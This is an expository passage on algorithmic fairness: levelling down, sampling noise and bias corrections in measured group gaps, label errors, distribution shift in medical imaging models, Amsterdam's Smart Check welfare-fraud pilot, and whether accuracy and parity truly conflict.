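Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that much of the field levels down by default. Developers minimize a gap, the easiest way to do so is often to make a well-served group worse off, and nobody reports that this happened. Mittelstadt et al. think levelling down needs a justification that researchers almost never give. They propose levelling up instead, by setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group, such as a minimum cancer detection rate, and sacrificing accuracy only to reach it.

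The objection to levelling down is older than machine learning. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must see something good in blinding the sighted so that they are no better off than the blind. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, accepted that equality makes such a world better in one respect, even though it is much worse overall and nobody should bring it about. On this view, levelling down has a real benefit, which has to be weighed against its costs.

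Defenders of equal error rates can also give reasons that don't depend on equality being good in itself. If a police face search wrongly flags one group ten times as often as another, that group bears more of the burden of security that everybody enjoys, and its members may reasonably see this as a sign of lower standing. Equal error rates would spread the burden. They would also give the group that now faces fewer errors, which often has more influence, a reason to demand a better system.

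These reasons are more persuasive for some errors than for others. The state imposes wrongful stops on people, and sharing that risk equally is a recognizable demand of justice. But missing more tumors in group A does not improve the standing of patients in group B, and a hospital can create pressure for improvement by publishing the gap. Even for police searches, an agency can often use the system less or stop using it, which reduces wrongful stops in both groups instead of adding them in one.

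Many people give up benefits for equality. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payoffs over an alternative that was better for everyone. This suggests that the preference is common, but it doesn't show that an operator may act on it at other people's expense.

### A test for any proposed fix

An evaluator can check a proposed fix in four steps:

1. **Compare every group before and after.** List each group's false positives and false negatives as well as its total error. If the worst-off group does better, the fix is not levelling down, and the open question is how much the others may lose.
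2. **If no group's errors fall, look for other gains.** A programme with a fixed number of places may give a place wrongly denied to someone in A to a person in B. If nobody gains in this way either, the fix is levelling down.
3. **Compare the fix with random errors.** Take the old system and work out the result of reversing random decisions in the better-off group until its gap matches that of the fix. To raise a group's error from *e* to *e*′, the share to reverse is (*e*′ − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). If the fix is worse than this for some group and better for none, reject it, however much anyone values equality.
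4. **Find the worst-off group's best result.** Train a model for that group's benefit alone. If its error falls, there is a better fix to look for. If the group still has the higher error under its own best model, the inputs are skewed, and closing the rest of the gap takes either better data or deliberate harm to the other group.

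## Testing whether the frontier holds on new data

Every comparison so far has treated measured error rates as the true ones. But an evaluator measures them on a sample of people, and a candidate that does well on one sample may do worse on the next. This especially affects frontiers, because they keep the candidates with the lowest errors and the smallest gaps, some of which did well by chance. If the evaluator tests the same candidates on new people, the frontier will usually move up and to the right.

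### Gaps that come from chance

Suppose a system is wrong about 10% of people in each of two groups, and an evaluator tests it on 1,000 people from group A and 100 from group B. Each measured error rate has a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the true rate and n is the number of people tested. That is 0.95 percentage points for A and 3 points for B. The difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of √(0.95² + 3²) = 3.15 points. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 times that, so the evaluator will measure an average gap of about 2.5 points even though the true gap is zero. About one test in nine will show a gap of more than 5 points.

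Nearly all of this noise comes from group B. Testing another 9,000 people from group A would lower the average gap only to 2.4 points, while testing another 300 from group B would lower it to 1.4. Total error, measured on all 1,100 people, has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, so a candidate's vertical position on the plot is more than three times as uncertain as its horizontal position.

The same calculation applies to the five imaginary candidates. If C2 had been tested on 900 people in A and 100 in B, the 95% interval for its 5-point gap would run from about −2 to 12 points, where a negative gap means that A has the higher error. C3's 3-point gap is well inside that interval.

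The gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates grows with the number of groups. In this table, every group has 100 people and a true error rate of 10%.

| Number of groups | Average measured gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 13.5 |

Worst-group error has the same problem. With eight such groups, the highest measured error rate averages more than 14%. An evaluator who divides people by race, sex and age will therefore tend to find a larger gap than one who divides them by sex alone, even if the system is equally accurate for every group.

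### Choosing the best of many candidates

On average, noise makes a nearly fair candidate's gap look too large, but picking the candidate with the smallest measured gap makes that candidate's gap look too small. Suppose 20 candidates all have true error rates of 10% in A and 15% in B, and the evaluator tests them on 1,000 people from A and 100 from B. Each candidate has about a 9% chance of showing a gap below 1 point, so if their measurement errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. The evaluator would then report near-parity for a system with a true gap of 5 points. Candidates tested on the same people tend to fail on the same hard cases, so 20 real candidates offer fewer than 20 independent chances. But a developer may compare thousands of threshold pairs, which makes a misleadingly small gap more likely.

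Tuning a single model can mislead in the same way. If a developer adjusts B's threshold until the measured gap in error rates is zero on these 1,100 people, the threshold partly fits noise in the sample, and the true gap will still be about 2.5 points on average.

The remedy is to choose candidates on one set of people and measure them on another, as Cruz and Hardt did with their 11,000 models. The evaluator should then report every chosen candidate, including any that are dominated on the new data. Dropping those and calling the rest the frontier would mean selecting again, this time on the test data. But splitting the data makes each measurement noisier. With 50 of B's 100 people left for the final test, the standard deviation of B's error rate rises from 3 points to 4.2.

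### Bootstrap intervals and corrected gaps

The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around a gap. The evaluator draws people at random from each group in the test set, allowing repeats, until the new sample of each group is as large as the original. The evaluator recalculates the gap, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a frontier, the evaluator can score all the candidates on each resample and count how often each one is undominated. If a candidate is undominated in only half the resamples, the evidence that it belongs on the frontier is weak.

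However, the bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias in the gap, and it can make it worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six disparity measures, including the difference, the ratio and the variance of the groups' rates, and found that all six overstate disparity on average. For the variance they could calculate by how much:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

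One correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, noise alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. After the correction, the estimates of disparity centre on the true value of zero.

A bootstrap sample adds a second source of noise, because each resample differs from the original sample, which already differs from the population. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap estimate, which they call a double correction. They ran 1,000 simulations with 100 groups and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

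| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the ordinary bootstrap interval never included the true disparity of zero. The same error could mislead an auditor working with real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult census data and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group had about 15 people, or 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, so an auditor would have reported a definite disparity by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

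A test with 15 people in a group could miss a large gap, so an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the model is fair. The correction applies only to the variance, and Lum and colleagues offer no equivalent for the difference or the ratio. An evaluator who uses another measure can shuffle the group labels at random many times, recalculating the gap after each shuffle, to estimate how large a gap chance would produce if group membership made no difference.

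### Confidence bounds for the frontier

These methods deal with one candidate at a time. An auditor may instead want to know whether a system falls short of the frontier. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, show that a plot can easily give the wrong answer. They evaluated one model on two random draws of COMPAS test data, and at accuracies between 62% and 66%, one of the resulting curves had clearly larger gaps between groups than the other. A reader who took the curves for two different methods would have wrongly rejected one.

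Their solution is to draw a band around the curve. They train one YOTO network and measure its accuracy and gap at a chosen trade-off setting on held-out data. They then put an interval around each measurement. One formula they use for accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin of

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

where α is the permitted chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 points for 1,000 people and 13.6 points for 100. From these intervals they derive a range for the smallest gap achievable at that accuracy. If a system's gap is above the range, a better model probably exists. If it is inside the range, sampling error could explain the shortfall.

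The top of the band is easier to establish than the bottom. Measuring one model can show that a gap is achievable, but showing that no smaller gap is achievable requires an estimate of how far the YOTO network falls short of the best possible model. The guarantee also applies to only one accuracy level at a time, so it doesn't ensure that the whole curve lies inside the band.

Liu and Molinari estimate the set of achievable group errors. Because the set is convex, an evaluator can recover it from its support function, which records how far the set extends in each direction. This requires finding the lowest achievable weighted sum of the two groups' errors for every weighting. Liu and Molinari estimate the function from a sample and work out how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. They can then test whether a given algorithm is on the frontier and whether the best algorithm would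 ignore a particular input, and they can estimate how far an algorithm is from the fairest point.

These tests could matter in United States courts, where an employer whose hiring process disadvantages a protected group can defend it as a business necessity. The challenger can still win by showing that another process would meet the same need with less disparity. Rejecting the hypothesis that the employer's algorithm is on the frontier is evidence that such a process exists, although the challenger may still have to find it. The test assumes that the inputs vary smoothly, so categories such as job title need a little random noise added first.

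Limited data also affect the model itself. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied a developer who picks a point on the frontier and estimates the corresponding model from a sample. Their main results are for linear regression with two groups and a single model for both. They found that estimation can affect the groups very unevenly, raising one group's error and lowering the other's. The developer then ends up with a different trade-off from the one intended, even when the overall loss from estimation is small.

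They also worked out how to divide the sample between the two groups. If the groups' outcomes depend on the inputs in similar ways, the developer should collect more data from the group that has more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more variable inputs. If the relationships are very different and the developer doesn't already know how the inputs are distributed, the split should be closer to even. Their bound on the estimation error applies to every point on the frontier at once and shrinks with the square root of the group sample sizes, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data from both groups.

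### Wrong labels

More data won't help if the recorded outcomes are wrong. If a share *f* of a group's labels is wrong at random, a true error rate *e* is measured as *e* + *f*(1 − 2*e*). With 10% of labels wrong in both groups, C1's error rates of 5% and 20% are measured as 14% and 26%, and its gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. If only B's labels are wrong, the gap grows to 21 points.

True positive rates can be affected far more, because the effect of label errors on them depends on the base rate. Take two groups of 10,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 5%, and a system that flags 80% of the people who are really positive and 5% of everyone else in both groups. Now suppose that 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. In the first group, 250 of the 5,000 people labelled positive are really negative. In the second, 475 of the 950 are. The measured true positive rates are 76.3% and 42.5%,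 a gap of about 34 points, although the real rate is 80% in both groups.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) used real datasets to test how label errors affect calibration error. They kept each model fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random and recalculated the calibration error for the largest and smallest groups. On every dataset, it changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. On an income prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%.

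They then flipped some of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. Flipping even 5% of the labels could noticeably change the results for small groups. Methods designed to cope with wrong labels didn't solve the problem. In an image experiment, these methods kept the majority group's calibration stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the minority group's calibration was sensitive to even a low rate of wrong labels.

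Labeling errors in real data are rarely completely random. Annotators may misjudge one group more often than another, and a model trained on their labels can learn the same mistakes and look accurate when tested on labels that contain them. Labels biased against a group can also create a trade-off between accuracy and parity that would not exist with correct labels. An evaluator can get some idea of the problem by having experts relabel a random sample from each group and recalculating the gap between groups.

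Records of group membership can be wrong too. US auditors who lack data on race often estimate it from surnames and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies the bias these estimates introduce into measured disparities and proposes a way to bound it when its exact size is unknown.

### Medical models that were fair only where they were trained

Even a large, correctly labelled test set represents only the population it came from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it is used on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how this shift affects a frontier in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect three conditions or the absence of any finding, then tested them on five other collections of X-rays from the United States, Spain and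 Vietnam.

The gap was the difference between groups in the rate of whichever error would leave sick patients untreated. Ordinary training produced large gaps on the Boston data. For an enlarged heart, the false negative rates of patients aged 18–40 and 80–100 differed by about 20 percentage points. Some fairness methods closed this gap with little loss of overall performance, so the plot of these results looked very encouraging.

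Models that performed better overall in Boston generally did so at the other hospitals too, but fairness did not carry over reliably. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a way of grouping patients. In five of them, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the positive relationship was weak. Models on the Boston frontier were often no longer on the frontier when the data came from other hospitals.

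Part of the explanation is that moving a model to a new hospital changes its error rates by different amounts for different groups. In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points. A developer can't predict this from the original gap alone, and needs at least some data from the new site to learn how each group's errors will change.

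A developer without such data has to pick a model using only results from the original hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for doing this and checked the picks in 42 external settings. Picking the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than picking the model with the smallest original gap. They report p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for such comparisons, but the test they used can't produce a value that small from 42 settings. They seem to have treated their 1,000 bootstrap resamples as independent data. The averages are still useful evidence, but much weaker than such small p-values would imply.

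*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) disputes the advice to remove demographic information, arguing that removing it can create new bias. In one experiment, the researchers deleted half the X-rays of women with the disease, so that about 21% of the women and 31% of the men in one test set had it. When base rates differ like this, evidence of disease is also evidence of sex, so a model that must hide a patient's sex may lose some evidence of disease. But the training and test data had the same altered mix, so the experiment doesn't show which models would stay fair at a new hospital.

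*FairGen* (2026) describes a method that generates synthetic medical images to improve results for under-represented groups. On three external datasets, the method's accuracy remained competitive, but it did better on some fairness measures than on others. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) found that apparent failures at new hospitals can partly reflect a different mix of patients. A model did worse at four hospitals than it had in internal tests, but at three of them the shortfall shrank or disappeared when the researchers counted only patients similar to those in the original data. The study measured overall performance, but an evaluator could apply the same matching within each group to see whether a gap comes from the patient mix.

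Few developers check this. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Only 27 tested their system at a hospital that had supplied no training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared results across groups of mothers. None set a fairness limit in advance or tested a fairness fix on new patients as they arrived.

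### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam ran a prospective test of Smart Check, a model it began developing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with real problems and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published an analysis of the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and returned the totals.

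The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center republished from MIT Technology Review. The original model gave these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

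| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the second row, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a weaker goal than equal false positive rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation. If the false positive share had been 13.7% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

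The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, and experts checked the applications it flagged. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

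To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. For past cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. For cases that had not, it did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. Other gaps grew, including the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not examined. Even so, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

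In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model in a live pilot lasting a few months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model flagged more people than the old process and was hardly any better at finding applications with problems.

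The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may disagree partly because there was no clear comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but MIT Technology Review reports that a human reviewed the same applications.

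It may be fair to call the bias result "inconclusive." The published accounts don't give the number of women and men in the pilot, but suppose there were 800 of each and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance alone would produce a 22% higher rate for women, or a larger difference, about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size could detect a large bias but couldn't rule out a moderate one.

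The excess of flags has a simpler explanation in the training data, where more than half of the cases had needed investigation. In normal operation, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this problem. The mix of cases greatly affects how many flags are correct. If a screen catches half of the problem applications and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, 63% of its flags are correct when half of all applications have problems, but only 11% are when 7% do.

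Nobody has established why the bias reversed, and a higher threshold wouldn't necessarily have fixed it. The applicants may have changed since 2022, and the city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgments. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the earlier success was luck.

The project had opponents throughout. In March 2022 a council of welfare recipients and advocates called on the city to stop it, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The pilot's manager wanted about another year of testing. But the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.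 It then went back to screening by caseworkers, although it had measured their bias and hadn't corrected it.

### Variation between training runs

Many models have different gaps between groups when they are trained again on the same data, and Amsterdam's might have too. A neural network usually starts from random values and is trained on examples in a random order. Two runs with the same data and settings can therefore reach almost the same total error while making different mistakes. A small group's error rate depends on only a few cases, so the gap can vary much more between runs than the total error does.

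Yang and colleagues trained each configuration three times with different random seeds and reported the spread of the results. Three runs estimate that spread only roughly. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* kept the same patients in the training and test sets for every seed, which is good practice because any difference between runs then comes from the training.

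Someone buying a finished model can ignore this variation, since the model will not change and a test on enough people will measure its gap. The variation matters to a researcher who claims that one training method is fairer than another, and to an operator who plans to retrain every few months. Neither should report only the best run, because choosing the seed with the smallest measured gap is another way of choosing the luckiest of many candidates.

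### Signs that a fair result is brittle

An evaluator should be suspicious of a small gap in any of these situations:

- The result for the smallest group depends on a few errors. If changing two or three outcomes would move the candidate off the frontier, the group is too small for the comparison.
- The developer chose the model, threshold or random seed on the same people who supplied the reported gap.
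- The gap is small at one setting and much larger at neighbouring settings. A real improvement usually changes gradually as the threshold moves.
- The share of true positives in the test data is far from the share expected in use, as it was in Amsterdam.
- The labels record the judgments of the people whose work the system will replace, and nobody has rechecked a sample from each group.
- The developer reduced the gap for one characteristic and didn't check others, or combinations such as women with a migration background.
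- All the data come from one site or one period. If results from a second site exist, each group's errors should have changed by similar amounts.
- Nobody decided before the live test how large a gap would stop the project, or how many people from each group the test would need to detect it.

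## Judging whether accuracy and parity really conflict

A frontier slopes downward by definition, so even one confirmed on new data doesn't show that parity has to reduce accuracy. Some researchers have proved that the conflict is unavoidable, others have proved that it disappears once the labels are correct, and others have measured it and found almost no conflict. Most of these results are compatible because they depend on different assumptions about the records and about what the system has to decide.

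### When the conflict is built in

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the decision to detain defendants before trial. In their model, detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime brings a benefit of 1, and every detention costs *c*, a number between 0 and 1. Let *p* be a defendant's probability of committing such a crime, given everything the algorithm knows, and let *d* be 1 if the rule detains the defendant and 0 if not. The value of a rule is then

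value = average of *d* × (*p* − *c*) over all defendants

Detaining someone adds value only when *p* is above *c*, so the best rule is a single threshold at *c* for everyone. If that rule leaves a gap in detention rates or false positive rates, closing it means deciding differently about some people, which must lower the value. The same holds for accuracy, which is the case *c* = 1/2.

The proof shows only that the loss is above zero. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that it can be large on the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) showed that its size depends on how closely the outcome is related to group membership. For example, if the facts that predict repayment also reveal a borrower's group, a lender can't equalize approval rates without ignoring some of what it knows about repayment.

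Under demographic parity, the base rates alone set a minimum error. If a share *p* of a group has a true outcome of yes and the system predicts yes for a share *s*, it must be wrong about at least |*s* − *p*| of the group. Parity makes *s* the same in both groups, so the two error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates. Zhao and Gordon proved this kind of limit in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference or more, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out.

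For the lender with 200 applicants, the base rates are 60% in group A and 48% in group B, so under parity at least one group must have an error rate of 6% or more. The lender's total error at parity was 30%, far above this minimum. The minimum matters most for very accurate systems, which would otherwise make almost no errors.

Accuracy and parity can conflict even when base rates are equal, if the available facts predict the outcome better in one group. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, call this a difference in separability. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. Within each group, the scores of people who would repay and people who wouldn't follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The averages of the two curves are 3 apart in group A and 2 apart in group B. With each group's threshold halfway between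 its averages, the false negative rate is 6.7% in A and 15.9% in B. Lowering B's threshold until its false negative rate is also 6.7% raises its false positive rate to 30.9% and its overall error from 15.9% to 18.8%.

The labels in this example are correct, so better labels wouldn't help. But if the lender found another fact that moved B's averages 3 apart, both groups would have the same error rates at their best thresholds, and the conflict would disappear. Dutta and colleagues derived a condition under which an extra feature improves separability in this way.

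### When biased records create the conflict

Suppose a lender has wrong labels for some of its 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Half of each group are strong applicants, of whom 80% would actually repay, and half are weak, of whom 20% would. Measured against true repayment, the best rule is to approve the strong applicants in both groups. This rule has a total error of 20% and no gap in approval rates, so accuracy and parity do not conflict.

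But the lender's records come from loan officers who wrongly marked half of B's good borrowers as defaulters. In those records, only 40% of B's strong applicants and 10% of its weak ones look creditworthy, so a model trained to match the records will reject everyone in B.

| Rule | Error against the records | True error | Gap in approval rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong applicants in A only | 21% | 26% | 50 |
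| Approve strong applicants in both groups | 23% | 20% | 0 |

An evaluator who plots error against these records will find that parity costs 2 points of accuracy. In fact it gains 6.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows when a fairness constraint corrects such mistakes without any change to the labels. In its model, the groups have equal base rates, and some of B's positive labels are flipped to negative at random. Random flips remove the same proportion of positives from B's strong and weak applicants, so under the correct rule the true positive rate in B's records is still 80%, the same as in A. The correct rule therefore satisfies equal opportunity even on the bad records. Rejecting everyone in B violates equal opportunity unless the lender also rejects everyone in A, which would raise the recorded error to 45%. A lender that minimizes recorded error under equal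 opportunity will therefore choose the correct rule.

This works as long as

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0

where *r* is B's share of the population, *η* is the error rate of the best rule and *ν* is the share of B's positives that the records mislabel. In the example, the left side is 0.44. If B is at most a quarter of the population and *η* is below one third, the condition holds for any *ν* short of 100%. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the result to other kinds of data, provided that the most accurate classifier is itself fair and robust.

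Other disparity measures can make the correct rule look unfair, depending on what is wrong with the records. The table shows what an evaluator would measure for group B under the correct rule. In group A, the three rates are 50%, 80% and 20%.

| Group B's records | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Half the positives marked negative | 50% | 80% | 40% |
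| Half the positives missing | 40% | 80% | 20% |

With flipped labels, equalized odds rules out the correct rule, because good borrowers whom the records call defaulters count as false positives. With missing people, demographic parity rules it out. Only equal opportunity allows it in both cases. (Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity also fails with flipped labels, but their counterexample depends on missing people. Flipping a label doesn't change whom a rule approves, and in this example demographic parity leads to the correct rule too.)

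The lender could instead reweight the data, counting each recorded positive in B three times so that positives make up half of B's records, as they do in A. This produces the correct rule here, but Blum and Stangl show that it can fail when some of B's labels are flipped and other people in B are missing from the data.

All of these repairs rely on the groups having equal base rates. Suppose the loan officers were right, and only 40% of B's strong applicants and 10% of its weak ones would repay. Parity would then reduce accuracy by 2 points, but the records would look exactly the same, so the lender couldn't tell from them whether the officers were right.

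### The evidence from simulated labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, demonstrated the same reversal in 2019 with trained models. They complained that researchers often cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models and then measure the models' accuracy against those labels. Since nobody has unbiased labels for the standard datasets, Wick and colleagues simulated data, including a version of COMPAS, in which they knew both the true label and the biased one. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when graded against the biased labels but more accurate when graded against the true ones.

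The result in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) depends heavily on how Wick and colleagues built the data. They made the true labels independent of group membership, so moving a model toward equal selection rates also moved it toward the true labels. They acknowledge that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, but doesn't fully do so, since a random classifier is also fair and isn't accurate. They add that where the groups really differ, enforcing parity could reduce accuracy and their conclusions don't apply. According to the review summary on the paper's page at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but were dissatisfied with the experiments.

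The simulations also covered selection bias, in which the training data are an unrepresentative sample of people. *How to be fair?* (2024), which reanalyses the experiments, notes that every fairness method failed under this kind of bias except Wick and colleagues' own, which also uses data on people whose outcomes are unknown. Their method penalizes the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities among these people, so a skewed training sample has less influence. The reanalysis also found cases in which minimizing a fairness measure does not produce the fairest possible distribution.

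Dutta and colleagues prove a more general theorem that is less useful as evidence. They show that for any fair classifier with less than the best possible accuracy on the given data, there is an "ideal" data distribution on which it would be both fair and optimal. This distribution exists whether or not the original data were biased, so its existence is not evidence about any particular dataset. An evaluator still needs a reason to think that the ideal distribution describes real people.

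### Four programmes with a fixed number of places

The theory does not establish how large the conflict is in practice. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured it in four programmes that could not help everyone in need.

| Programme | Cases selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people in four months | White, Black and Hispanic people |
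| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose, California | The riskiest of about 4,500 properties | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| Help for teachers' crowdfunding requests, United States | 1,000 projects in two months | Poorer schools and others |

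The first three were projects with government agencies. For the fourth, Rodolfa and colleagues imagined a programme using public data from the website DonorsChoose.

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases in which the predicted problem occurred. They measured fairness by equal opportunity, which compares the groups' true positive rates. The models had large gaps at first. In Johnson County, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity among students in San Salvador reached 250%.

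Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own threshold to close the gaps, while keeping the total number of selected cases fixed. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period. The gaps shrank substantially, and precision stayed within 1 percentage point of the unadjusted models' in every programme. In an early test across many models for Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points, or about a third of one person in 500.

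None of the differences was statistically significant, but some programmes had so few test periods that a significance test could miss a real loss. The small size of the differences is therefore better evidence than their lack of significance.

Parity reduced accuracy so little partly because the number of places was fixed. Suppose the outreach programme drops 50 people from one group just above the threshold, with an average risk of 45%, and adds 50 people from another group just below it, with an average risk of 41%. It then reaches two fewer people who would have returned to jail, which lowers precision by 0.4 points. Total error changes even less. In San Salvador, one point of precision corresponds to 100 students, so losing it adds 100 false positives and 100 false negatives among about 300,000 students, which raises total error by 0.07 points.

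Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where programmes can help more people, because the thresholds may then have to move further to close the gap. They also expect larger losses where the data are much less predictive for one group. They chose the programmes from their own work and present the results as counterexamples to a common assumption. All four programmes offer help or protection, so the findings may not carry over to detention or to lending without a fixed budget. In Johnson County, the recorded outcome was a jail booking, which depends partly on whom the police arrest, so high precision there means accurate predictions of bookings.

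### Seventeen methods on benchmark data

Benchmark studies report much worse results. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications on methods for reducing bias. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 of these methods on eight tasks, including predicting income, reoffending and credit risk. The study combined the methods with seven types of model and ran each combination 50 times on different random splits of the data.

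Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of these combinations. Across 11 measures of performance, the average share with a significant drop was 53%. Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of combinations, ranging from 59% when measured by the gap in selection rates to 24% when measured by the gap in error rates. In 25% of individual runs, fairness and performance both got worse.

Reweighting had the best overall record, but even so, fairness rose while performance fell in 50% to 61% of its runs. Both got worse in 12% and both improved in 27%, so fairness and performance did not always conflict.

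These percentages show how often performance fell, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues measured how far it fell. Chen and colleagues also report effect sizes, but relative to the variation between runs, so a fall of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across splits, a loss of a quarter of a point is a "large" effect, though it would look negligible in Rodolfa and colleagues' results.

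Many of the failures also occur because the method was designed for a different measure from the one used to judge it. Reject option classification, for example, changes a model's least confident decisions and has a separate version for each fairness goal. The version for selection rates made both accuracy and the gap in selection rates worse in only 1.3% of runs. When Chen and colleagues instead measured fairness by the average gap in true and false positive rates, both accuracy and fairness got worse in 22.6% of runs.

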